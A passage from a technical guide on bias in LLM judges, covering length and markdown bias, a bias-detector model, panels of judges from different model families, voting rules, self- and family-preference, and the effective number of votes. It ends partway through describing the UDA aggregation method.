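Wang and colleagues did not test length or formatting. These may be harder to make uninformative than a made-up poll result, which can be deleted, because they are part of the answer and are often related to its quality. But a developer can easily apply the same principle by adding, for every pair with a padded wrong answer, a pair in which the longer answer is better because it contains something the reader needs. The judge then has to read the content to fit both pairs.

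Transfer to features outside the training data is less reliable in the other studies. Park and colleagues did not target specific features, yet their Llama judge improved on all six types of misleading answer in their test. Their reward model improved on three types and got worse on the other three. Its biggest loss was on answers that repeat a familiar idea, such as the usual meaning of an idiom, instead of following the instruction. Its accuracy on these fell from 91.7% to 58.3%, or from 11 to seven of the 12 pairs. Vicuna's result on GPTOut also suggests that a judge can improve on the flaws it has seen and not on others.

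### When the judge can't be retrained

Developers can't change the weights of most commercial judges. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues propose training a second model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, to check the judge's verdicts.

The detector receives the question, the answers, the judge's verdict, the judge's name and definitions of four biases. It writes an analysis of whether the verdict is biased and ends with "Yes" or "No". If it answers "No", the verdict stands. If it answers "Yes", the judge reads the analysis and decides again, and the detector checks the new verdict. This repeats until the detector finds no bias, up to a maximum number of rounds.

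To create training data for length bias, Yang and colleagues take math problems with a correct worked solution and a wrong one, and reduce the correct solution to its final number. In a problem about children following an ice cream truck, for example, the correct answer becomes just "25", while the wrong answer keeps its full calculation, which gives 5. If a judge picks the correct solution when it is shown in full but the wrong one after the correct solution is shortened, they label the second verdict as biased.

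A larger reasoning model then explains why each verdict is or isn't biased. Yang and colleagues keep only the explanations that reach the right label and fine-tune a smaller reasoning model on them. The final set has about 1,670 explanations, 450 of them about length. The others cover answer order, claims about majority opinion, and emotional tone.

The table shows eight judges' accuracy on the length test, with an 8-billion-parameter detector. The first column of figures is calculated from the paper's counts of correct and incorrect verdicts.

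| Judge | Both solutions in full | Correct answer cut to a number | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 71.6% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4% | 52.8% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.6% | 76.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.8% | 22.6% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.8% | 74.2% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4% | 20.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 56.2% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.5% | 61.9% | 93.7% |

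The detector raised accuracy by 37 points on average. For GPT-4o, it recovered almost exactly the accuracy lost by shortening the correct answer. Prompting a judge to avoid the bias helped far less, raising Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 56.2% to only 57.6%.

Removing length bias cannot by itself explain Llama 3.1 8B's rise to 92%, because this judge was right less than half the time when both solutions were complete. The detector must also be helping it identify the correct answer. That help is useful, but it means part of the gain in the table comes from correcting errors of judgment rather than from reducing length bias.

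A further test supports this reading. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it received only the detector's "Yes" or "No", and to 91.2% when it also saw the analysis. The analysis compares the two answers, so it gives the judge evidence about their content as well as a warning.

The explanations also kept the detector from learning a shortcut. Yang and colleagues trained another version on the labels alone and tested it on math problems where the longer answer was always correct. Its accuracy dropped to zero, apparently because it had learned to favor short answers. The version trained on explanations remained accurate on the same problems. The label-only version's bias, the opposite of a preference for long answers, would have gone unnoticed on the original test, where that version was highly accurate.

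The gains were smaller on existing benchmarks. In the length-bias tests, the 8B detector raised the judges' average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1% on LLMBar and from 70.5% to 72.6% on JudgeBench, though two of the eight judges got worse on LLMBar. A 14B detector did better, reaching 79.2% on LLMBar and 77.3% on JudgeBench. The original test is extreme because its correct answers average two tokens and its wrong ones 139, and a judge may reasonably prefer an answer that shows some working. Length differences in real comparisons are usually smaller and harder to separate from quality.

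With GPT-4o as the judge, running the detector adds about 1.5 seconds and a quarter of a cent per comparison. The length tests measure correctness, not human preference, and formatting is not one of the four biases. The detector's instructions define length bias only as a preference for longer answers. For a 2026 judge that marks padding down, a developer would need to add examples of wrongly preferring shorter answers and retrain the detector.

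## Building a panel of judges from different model families

A developer can also combine several unmodified judges in a panel. Judges tend to favor answers from their own model family, so mixing families limits how much any one family benefits. Some panels have also agreed with people more closely than a larger single judge did. The 2024 test that made panels popular did not measure length or style bias.

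### The procedure

1. Choose judges from different developers, usually three. Two sizes of the same model are likely to share preferences.
2. Give each judge the same prompt and answers, with the answers in both orders if the judges compare pairs.
3. Have each judge work alone. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, every group that debated its verdicts was less accurate than its strongest member working alone, by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points.
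4. Combine the verdicts by a rule chosen beforehand, and keep the individual verdicts so that disagreements remain visible.

### Ties and outliers under each voting rule

| Rule | Ties | One outlying judge |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Impossible with two options and an odd number of judges | Has no effect if the others agree |
| Average | Rare | Moves the result by its error divided by the number of judges |
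| Median | Rare with an odd number of judges | Has little effect if the others agree |
| Unanimity | Any disagreement counts as a rejection | Can block any answer |

Majority votes tie less often when the panel has an odd number of judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested panels drawn from 32 models on classification tasks. Panels of four or eight tied on 2.1% to 12.3% of items on average, and panels of five or seven on at most 1.3%. Odd panels can still tie because judges with three options can split three ways.

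Averaging works for numerical scores, but a single judge can decide the result. Suppose two judges give an answer 8 out of 10 and a third gives it 2, while all three give a rival answer 7. The first answer loses on the average, 6 to 7, but wins on the median, 8 to 7.

Some outliers are software failures. If a judge's reply is garbled, the program that reads it may record a score of zero. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) found that this happened in 0.6% of replies on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, but the smallest judge failed on 33% of one set of multilingual prompts. If that judge is one of three and the right score is 6, the zeros lower the panel's average score on those prompts by 0.33 × 6 / 3, or about 0.7 points.

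Acharya and colleagues prove that a single faulty judge can shift an average without limit, however many judges there are. The proof relies on scores far outside the scale, which a developer can reject automatically. Rerunning failed replies would also remove the zeros they produce. The median is more useful against a judge that gives valid but strange scores. Averaging works better when judges make only random errors.

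The choice between the median and the average matters most when judges disagree. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median of three judges. If they score an answer 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 and the average is 0.67, a score that none of them gave. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the median had no clear advantage because the three judges agreed closely. The panel was still consistently stricter than human experts, and neither the median nor the average can correct an error that all the judges share.

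A judge that disagrees with the rest of the panel may be the only one that detected a mistake. Requiring a unanimous vote to accept an answer prevents the other judges from overruling that judge, but it also rejects more correct answers. If three independent judges each accept 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, all three will accept 86% of the correct answers and only 6% of the wrong ones.

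Real judges often miss the same mistakes, so the benefit is smaller. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested every committee of one to six judges from a pool of six open models. The committees reviewed 492 database queries that the researchers had checked for correctness by running them. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best committees of two or three also accepted nearly all the correct queries, but they still accepted somewhat below 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected many more correct ones.

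When judges rarely reject anything, a panel can catch more invalid outputs by letting a few objections reject an output, even without a majority. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), majority voting by such judges caught only 19.2% of invalid outputs. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of valid ones.

A strict rule can also look better than it is if it drops the hard cases. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combined verdicts from different wordings of a prompt. On one set of rated conversations, keeping only the items on which more than half the verdicts agreed gave a correlation of 0.62 with human scores, compared with 0.55 for averaging. Using the average for the dropped items lowered the correlation to 0.51. A developer comparing rules should therefore score all of them on the same items.

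### The original panel

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) introduced the Panel of LLM Evaluators in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They combined three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared the panel with GPT-4, then the usual judge.

In the first test, the judges saw a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and decided whether the chatbot was correct. The panel took a majority vote. The table shows kappa with human annotators on three question sets:

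| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but Haiku alone did slightly better on HotpotQA. Two further tests, which didn't include GPT-4 as a judge, used questions that took several searches to answer. The panel again came just behind its best member, scoring 0.896 against Haiku's 0.898 in one test and 0.871 against Command R's 0.886 in the other. The best member varied from set to set, so a panel is a reasonable choice for a developer who can't tell in advance which judge will do best.

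GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt. Verga and colleagues had chosen the prompt that worked best on average across the judges. When they told GPT-4 not to overthink and made a few smaller changes to the prompt, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt lowered GPT-3.5's kappa to 0.509 and the panel's to 0.699. When GPT-4 and the panel each used their better prompt, the panel still led, but by 0.04 instead of 0.14.

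The second test ranked nine chatbots on 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. The panel averaged its judges' scores, because three judges using a five-point scale often had no majority. Its ranking correlated at 0.917 with Arena's human ranking, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 and 0.883 each for Haiku and GPT-3.5 alone. With so few chatbots, a few changes in rank account for these differences. Among other errors, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the human ranking had it fourth.

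Verga and colleagues also measured how far each judge's accuracy figure for a chatbot differed from the human one. A judge that overrates every chatbot by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so the variation in error between chatbots matters most. On HotpotQA, the standard deviation of the error was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. On another dataset, each judge overrated its own model more than any other judge did. The panel's members were among the chatbots tested, so the panel still included these favorable votes, but each was only one vote in three.

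The panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, so it was seven to eight times cheaper. The saving came from using small models, since a panel of three large models would cost about three times as much as a single large judge.

Verga and colleagues tested for self-preference bias but did not isolate length or style. In the question-answering tests, human annotators judged only whether an answer contained the reference answer. The results therefore can't show whether using a panel reduced bias toward padding or markdown.

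### Telling self-preference from good answers

A judge that usually picks its own answers may be biased, or it may write the best answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated the two by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer,

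rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

If a judge ranks its own answer 2nd and the other judges rank it 4.3rd on average, the bias is +2.3 places. All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality cancels out. The average bias was +1.22 places, and all eight judges favored their own answers.

Here are five of the judges, with two other measures. Score bias is the same comparison using scores from 0 to 5, and the win rate is how often a judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

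| Judge | Rank bias | Score bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The Qwen judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. The win rate would not show this bias, because their answers were the weakest of the eight. Scores can also obscure bias. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher, probably because it graded every answer harshly.

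However, rank bias has a ceiling. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its bias could hardly exceed +1. Its measured bias of +0.97 is close to that maximum, so the score doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was +1.24 with the names hidden and +1.15 with them shown. The judges must be responding to something in the answers, such as their style or the kind of evidence they cite.

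This may not all be bias. A judge might value a real strength that the others overlook, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. Other studies use different standards for quality. *Beyond the Surface* compares a judge's scores with those of three outside models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether a judge picks its own wrong answers more often than wrong answers from a similarly capable model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that raw differences between self-scores and other scores ranged from −0.90 to +1.09 across ten judges, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

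### Preference for the same family

A panel can exclude a model from judging its own answers and still include another model from the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges are biased too. They took one judge from each of four open-weight families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, and no judge saw its own output. This produced 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges).

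Support here means a family's average result, counting a win as 1, a loss as 0, and a tie or a verdict that changed with the order of the answers as 0.5. The corrected measure of favoritism compares, for example, the support Qwen's answers get from the Qwen judge with the support they get from the other three judges. The usual measure compares the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives other families, so if Qwen writes better answers, a fair Qwen judge will look biased.

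The table gives both measures. The second column of figures is calculated from the first, which is possible because each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2.

| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's support for other families | Usual measure | Other judges' support for it | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | +0.057 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
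| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | +0.056 | 0.509 | +0.034 |

The usual measure of a judge's bias toward its own family had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality across the four families. It makes Qwen, which had the strongest answers, look very biased and Yi, which had the weakest, look fair. The corrected measure shows that both got the same lift from their own judges. All four families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

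The effect did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the comparisons. It fell by 61% when they controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge, which fits the earlier evidence that judges overrate likely text. Predictability still may not be the cause, since a family's shared habits could make its text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

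These judges were poor by current standards. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Each such pair counted as a tie, which hides any favoritism, so the true lift could be larger. Ansari and colleagues found a similar pattern in much newer models, with judges ranking their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate the preference for other models in its family.

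Awuni and colleagues also compared a panel of all four families with a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates. The two panels gave different outcomes in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement between judges, since removing one family from the four-family panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

### Excluding or balancing families

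A developer can exclude judges related to the model that wrote the answer, or include one judge from each candidate's family so that their favoritism roughly cancels out. *DLawBench* excludes judges from the same company as the model being graded and averages the scores of the remaining two. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) tried dropping related judges from a panel of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This moved scores by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed no rankings.

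Excluding judges from a chatbot's own model family can introduce a new bias, because different chatbots then face different judges. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the statements it checked, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. Suppose a developer scores each chatbot by averaging these pass rates, leaving out the judge from its own family. A Google chatbot would lose the strictest judge and get about 59%, while an equally good Anthropic chatbot would lose the most lenient and get about 48%. That 11-point gap is larger than any of the family lifts that Awuni and colleagues measured.

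Pairwise comparison avoids the problem if the developer excludes judges from both candidates' families, since the same judges then judge both answers. For single scores, the developer can subtract each judge's average score before combining them, if every judge has scored a common set of answers. The cleanest option is to draw judges only from families with no candidates, but this is hard to arrange on a leaderboard that covers every major developer.

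Balancing keeps the panel the same for every candidate, but it cancels favoritism only if all the judges favor their own families equally. The lifts for Gemma and Llama differed by five points, which in a panel of four could leave Gemma a point or two ahead of where it should be. A candidate from a family with no judge on the panel is also at a disadvantage.

For a comparison of a few chatbots, excluding judges from the families of both chatbots in each pair is probably better. For a large leaderboard, a fixed balanced panel is simpler, and the developer can check whether removing any one family from the panel changes the ranking.

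### How many judges, and how large

Most of the benefit comes from the first two or three judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, then measured how far each model's average rating was from people's. Groups of three different models using the same prompt and scale reduced this error by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. When the prompt and scale could vary too, the reductions were 37% and 35%. A fourth and fifth judge added little. The models rated single sentences, so the percentages may not carry over to comparing chatbot answers.

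Each added judge helps less because judges make many of the same errors, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found. A panel may not beat its best member. *SLMJury* tried all ten panels of three from its five most accurate judges, and the best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) recommends three or four models from different families, but notes that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal.

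Replacing some of a panel's strongest judges with weaker ones can make the panel more accurate. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced at most two. The models they removed ranked in the top six individually, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Panel accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points because the strong models had duplicated one another.

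A weaker judge helps only if it is competent. When Apartsin and Aperstein added judges that agreed poorly with the rest, the panel's reliability (a measure of agreement between judges) fell from 0.70 with two judges to 0.40 with four. They suggest weighting each judge by its agreement with the others, which requires no human labels. When they added three deliberately broken judges to a panel of four, the correlation between the panel's plain average and reference scores fell from 0.238 to 0.126. With weighting, the correlation for the same seven judges was 0.228. But the weighting failed when five bad judges shared the same error, because they outnumbered the four good ones and became the consensus.

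Small models are a sensible choice when the task is easy for them, as in Verga and colleagues' test, where the judges mainly had to match an answer to a reference. On a hard math problem, three small judges may all miss a mistake, so a single strong judge is probably a better use of the money.

With majority voting, a developer can also save calls by using the third judge only when the first two disagree, since its vote can't change the result otherwise. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 11.1% of statements. Starting with those two would average 2.11 calls per statement instead of three and give the same verdicts.

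## Whether a panel cancels length and style preference

A panel weakens self-preference because each judge tends to favor a different model. It weakens a preference for length or markdown only if the judges differ on it, and most judges have the same preference on markdown. Averaging leaves a shared preference in place, and majority voting can make it stronger. The studies closest to this question don't report the length or style bias of voting panels, so part of the answer has to be calculated.

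### Averaging the five audited judges

In Soumik's audit, the five judges' length scores ranged from −0.12 to +0.44 and their style scores from +0.10 to +0.76. The averages were +0.18 for length and +0.53 for style, the same figures a developer would get by pooling all five judges' verdicts and computing one signed score for each bias.

The length scores partly cancel because two of the five judges leaned toward shorter answers. The average absolute length score is 0.25, and cancellation reduces it by about a quarter. All five judges leaned toward markdown, so those scores don't cancel. The panel would be less biased toward markdown than Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.76) but about five times as biased as GPT-4o alone (+0.10).

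Mixing model families doesn't cancel style preference. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from three developers, and they average only +0.03 on length but +0.50 on style. The two human readers averaged +0.13 on style for some of the same pairs.

The cancellation on length may not last either. The two negative scores are small enough to be due to chance. If judges from 2026 generally penalize padding, as Lukassen and colleagues found, a panel of them would share a preference for shorter answers.

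Giving the judges different weights doesn't help much with style. A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest values, so no weighting of these five judges can score below +0.10. Reaching +0.10 requires giving GPT-4o all the weight, which means using a single judge instead of a panel.

The judges' style preferences cancel on only one type of question, creative writing. There, GPT-4o's score of −0.45 offsets three other judges' mild preference for markdown, and the five judges average +0.06. They average +0.76 on factual questions and +0.71 on math, where all five prefer markdown. A panel could therefore be nearly neutral on stories and strongly biased on technical answers.

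### Majority voting can strengthen a shared preference

Suppose three judges choose independently, never call a tie, and each pick the markdown version in 80% of pairs with equal content. The majority picks markdown when all three do (0.8³ = 51.2% of pairs) or when exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%), about 90% in total. The signed score therefore rises from +0.60 for each judge to +0.79 for the panel. With nine such judges, the majority would pick markdown 98% of the time.

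The same thing happens with the three-family panel. If GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never called a tie, their style scores would mean they pick markdown in 55%, 84% and 86% of pairs, respectively. If they also voted independently, the majority would pick markdown in 86% of pairs, a signed score of +0.73, compared with +0.50 from averaging the three judges' scores.

Independence between judges usually improves a panel, but it makes a shared bias worse. If three judges each independently pick the markdown answer 80% of the time, their majority picks it about 90% of the time. If they always pick it on the same pairs, the majority picks it 80% of the time, as a single judge would. Real panels probably fall somewhere in between.

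When one answer is better, majority voting strengthens whichever way the judges already lean. Suppose the better answer is plain text and the other uses markdown. If each judge picks the better answer 60% of the time, a majority of three independent judges picks it 65% of the time. If markdown sways the judges so much that each picks the better answer only 40% of the time, the majority picks it only 35% of the time. A panel could therefore be more accurate than a single judge on pairs with a clear winner but more biased on close ones, and its overall agreement with people might still be higher.

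Averaging numerical scores avoids this amplification. If all three judges add half a point for markdown, the panel's average includes the same half point.

### The effective number of votes

Panels are supposed to help because different judges make different mistakes. To check whether they do, an auditor can record a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right, then correlate the lists of two judges. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30 of 100 items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about nine. If both are in fact wrong on 17, the error correlation is

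(0.17 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.38

The effective number of votes turns the average of these correlations into a count:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation)

where k is the number of judges. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging k independent votes divides their random variation by k. Correlated votes vary together, so averaging them reduces the variation by less, and the formula gives the number of independent votes that would achieve the same reduction. Nine judges with a correlation of 0 count as nine votes, and nine with a correlation of 1 count as one.

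*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured a mean correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

At the same correlation, three judges would count as 1.7 votes and five as 1.95. Adding more judges could never raise the count above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

This figure measures how much a panel reduces random error, and it can be high even when the judges share a bias. If the plain answer is slightly better in every pair, the three judges that each pick markdown 80% of the time make independent errors. They therefore count as three full votes, but their majority is wrong in about 90% of pairs.

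### Nine judges on four datasets

The nine judges in that study came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Three of the four datasets test language inference. For MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each of these items has labels from 100 people, and the majority label is the answer key. The fourth is RewardBench. The study used 1,000 items from each dataset.

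The last column of the table comes from a simulation that keeps each judge's error rates but draws the votes independently:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

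The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. On 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, all nine judges were wrong, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

The best judge varied between datasets, as in Verga and colleagues' test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI but scored 68.3% on MNLI, nearly four points below the panel.

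Choosing judges from different families barely reduced the correlation between their errors. On MNLI, the two pairs of judges from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike, and the effective number of votes fell to 1.94.

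Human annotators' errors overlapped less than the LLM judges' errors did. The paper simulated panels of ten annotators by drawing labels from the 100 collected for each item. These panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine LLM judges.

The paper also reports results for other ways of combining the votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among judges, without an answer key, and gives more weight to judges that seem reliable. Another method weights each judge by its accuracy on labeled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations between judges' errors to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

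The paper concludes from this that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation, but its table suggests that one can, at least when labels are available. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Weighting by accuracy probably failed because the judges were fairly similar in accuracy and so received similar weights. A developer with labeled data should compare the panel with each of its members before paying for all of them.

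None of this measures length or style bias. The language-inference tasks have no competing answers that could differ in padding or markdown. RewardBench pairs do differ in both, but the paper doesn't relate the panel's errors to either.

### Tests with longer answers

Soumik ran an ensemble of judges from different families but left its results out of the paper's tables and referred readers to the released data. That data includes each judge's cached results, so a developer could also combine the judges' verdicts on the style pairs by majority vote without calling any model.

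In their July 2026 audit of Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, Yang and colleagues tested padding only on single judges. For juries, they measured only accuracy. They formed most juries by sampling one judge several times and taking the majority verdict. On LLMBar, the error correlation between repeated samples was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. By the formula above, five samples count as about 1.0 independent vote from a Qwen3 judge and 1.3 to 1.4 from a MiniMax judge.

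Extra votes therefore barely changed accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, because majority voting makes a judge that is usually wrong err more often.

Yang and colleagues cut the median prediction error on LLMBar from 7.8 percentage points to 0.8 by letting the judge's chance of being right vary from pair to pair. When the correlation between repeated verdicts on a pair is near 1, the judge is almost always right on some pairs and almost always wrong on others, so sampling it again mostly repeats the same verdict. If the judge prefers padded answers, sampling it again would presumably repeat that preference too.

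Juries that mixed different models were also less accurate than they would have been if the models' errors were independent. The models may share some errors because LLMBar's wrong answers are polished, but this result can't show how many.

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested length bias directly, although its judges debated instead of voting. One model, the judge, scores two answers and explains its scores. A second model, the critic, criticizes this judgment and gives its own, following a prompt that encourages it to disagree. The judge can then revise its scores, and its latest scores after three rounds decide the verdict.

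Ma and colleagues measured length bias on 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from CALM. They lengthened one answer in each pair, reran the whole procedure, and calculated the consistency rate, which is the share of verdicts that stayed the same. In the CALM pairs, the lengthened answer is always the one people had rejected.

Averaged over the nine combinations of judge and critic, the consistency rates were:

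| Pairs | Before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 72.9% | 65.3% | 65.8% |
| CALM | 75.2% | 66.1% | 66.1% |

Consistency fell in the first round for all nine combinations on both datasets, and further debate didn't restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but it may just make verdicts less stable. The critic's push for disagreement could change some verdicts even if both runs used identical answers, and the study didn't include such a repeat run. Consistency also fell in the tests of answer order, majority opinion and prior reasoning, as one would expect if debate added random variation. The consistency rate counts changes in either direction, so the drop doesn't show that debate made judges favor longer answers.

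In a second arrangement, several models judge each pair separately, and a meta-judge reads their judgments and either selects one or writes its own. With four models in the pool, consistency under lengthening changed by between −5.1 and +4.6 percentage points compared with the meta-judge working alone, and the average change was less than one point. This is the closest of these tests to a panel, and it gives little reason to expect that consulting more judges reduces length bias. However, a meta-judge has its own preferences, so a fixed voting rule might give different results.

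Ma and colleagues also tried adding one model debiased with PINE, a method that removes position bias by changing how a model processes the order of its input. With the PINE model as the critic in a debate, GPT-4o mini kept 83.1% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers swapped places, compared with 79.3% without a debate. The PINE model made little difference as one of several judges in a meta-judge's pool. Ma and colleagues didn't test a judge trained to ignore length or markdown, but such a judge might likewise have little influence as a minority member of a panel.

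### Modeling what the judges share

Some methods try to use the pattern of agreement between judges to find a bias. Zhao and colleagues' CARE, short for confounder-aware aggregation, models the correlations between judges. A confounder here is something other than quality, such as length, that affects several judges' scores at once. A simple model of this kind is

judge's score = a × quality + c × confounder + random error

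where a and c can differ from judge to judge.

Here is a made-up example with markdown as the confounder. Both judges score quality correctly, but judge 1 adds a full point for markdown and judge 2 adds 0.2:

| Answer | Quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Markdown | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 6.1 |

Averaging the judges' scores ranks the worse answer first. But the judges differ by 0.8 points on the markdown answer only because of their unequal bonuses. Subtracting a quarter of this difference from judge 2's score gives 5.7 − 0.2 = 5.5, which is the answer's true quality.

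If both judges added a full point, they would both give the markdown answer 6.5. Their scores would then match those of two unbiased judges reading a better answer, so no method could detect the bonus from these scores alone. Separating quality from style requires judges that react to style by different amounts, or outside information about which answers are better. Soumik's judges differ in their reactions, from +0.10 to +0.76, and a method could use those differences.

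*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that CARE reduced aggregation error by up to 25%. It argues that CARE must hit the limit it found for other methods, because judges from the same family are only slightly more correlated than judges from different families. The paper doesn't test this, and the argument seems weak to me for style. A preference for markdown shared by all families would produce this pattern of correlation, and CARE could still detect the preference if it is stronger in some judges than in others.

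### Pulling judges toward the consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, train a correction that moves each judge toward the average of all the judges. UDA stands for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, and "unsupervised" means that it uses no human labels. It builds on Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each comparison, a chatbot's rating changes by

K × (result − expected result)

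where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K, normally 32, sets how much one comparison counts. If two chatbots have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5 and the winner gains 16 points.

UDA adds a small neural network that chooses a new K for each comparison and replaces the result with a number between 0 and 1. Its inputs are embeddings of the two answers and of the answer the judge itself would have written. If the judge picks an answer very similar to its own, the network might set K to 10 and the result to 0.6, so the winner gains 1 point instead of 16.

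For training, Zhang and colleagues had ten models answer 500 prompts from Arena-Hard and judge one another's answers. They averaged the ten judges' ordinary Elo ratings and trained the network to bring each judge's ratings close to that average. They then applied the network, without retraining, to 100 new prompts with human preference labels.

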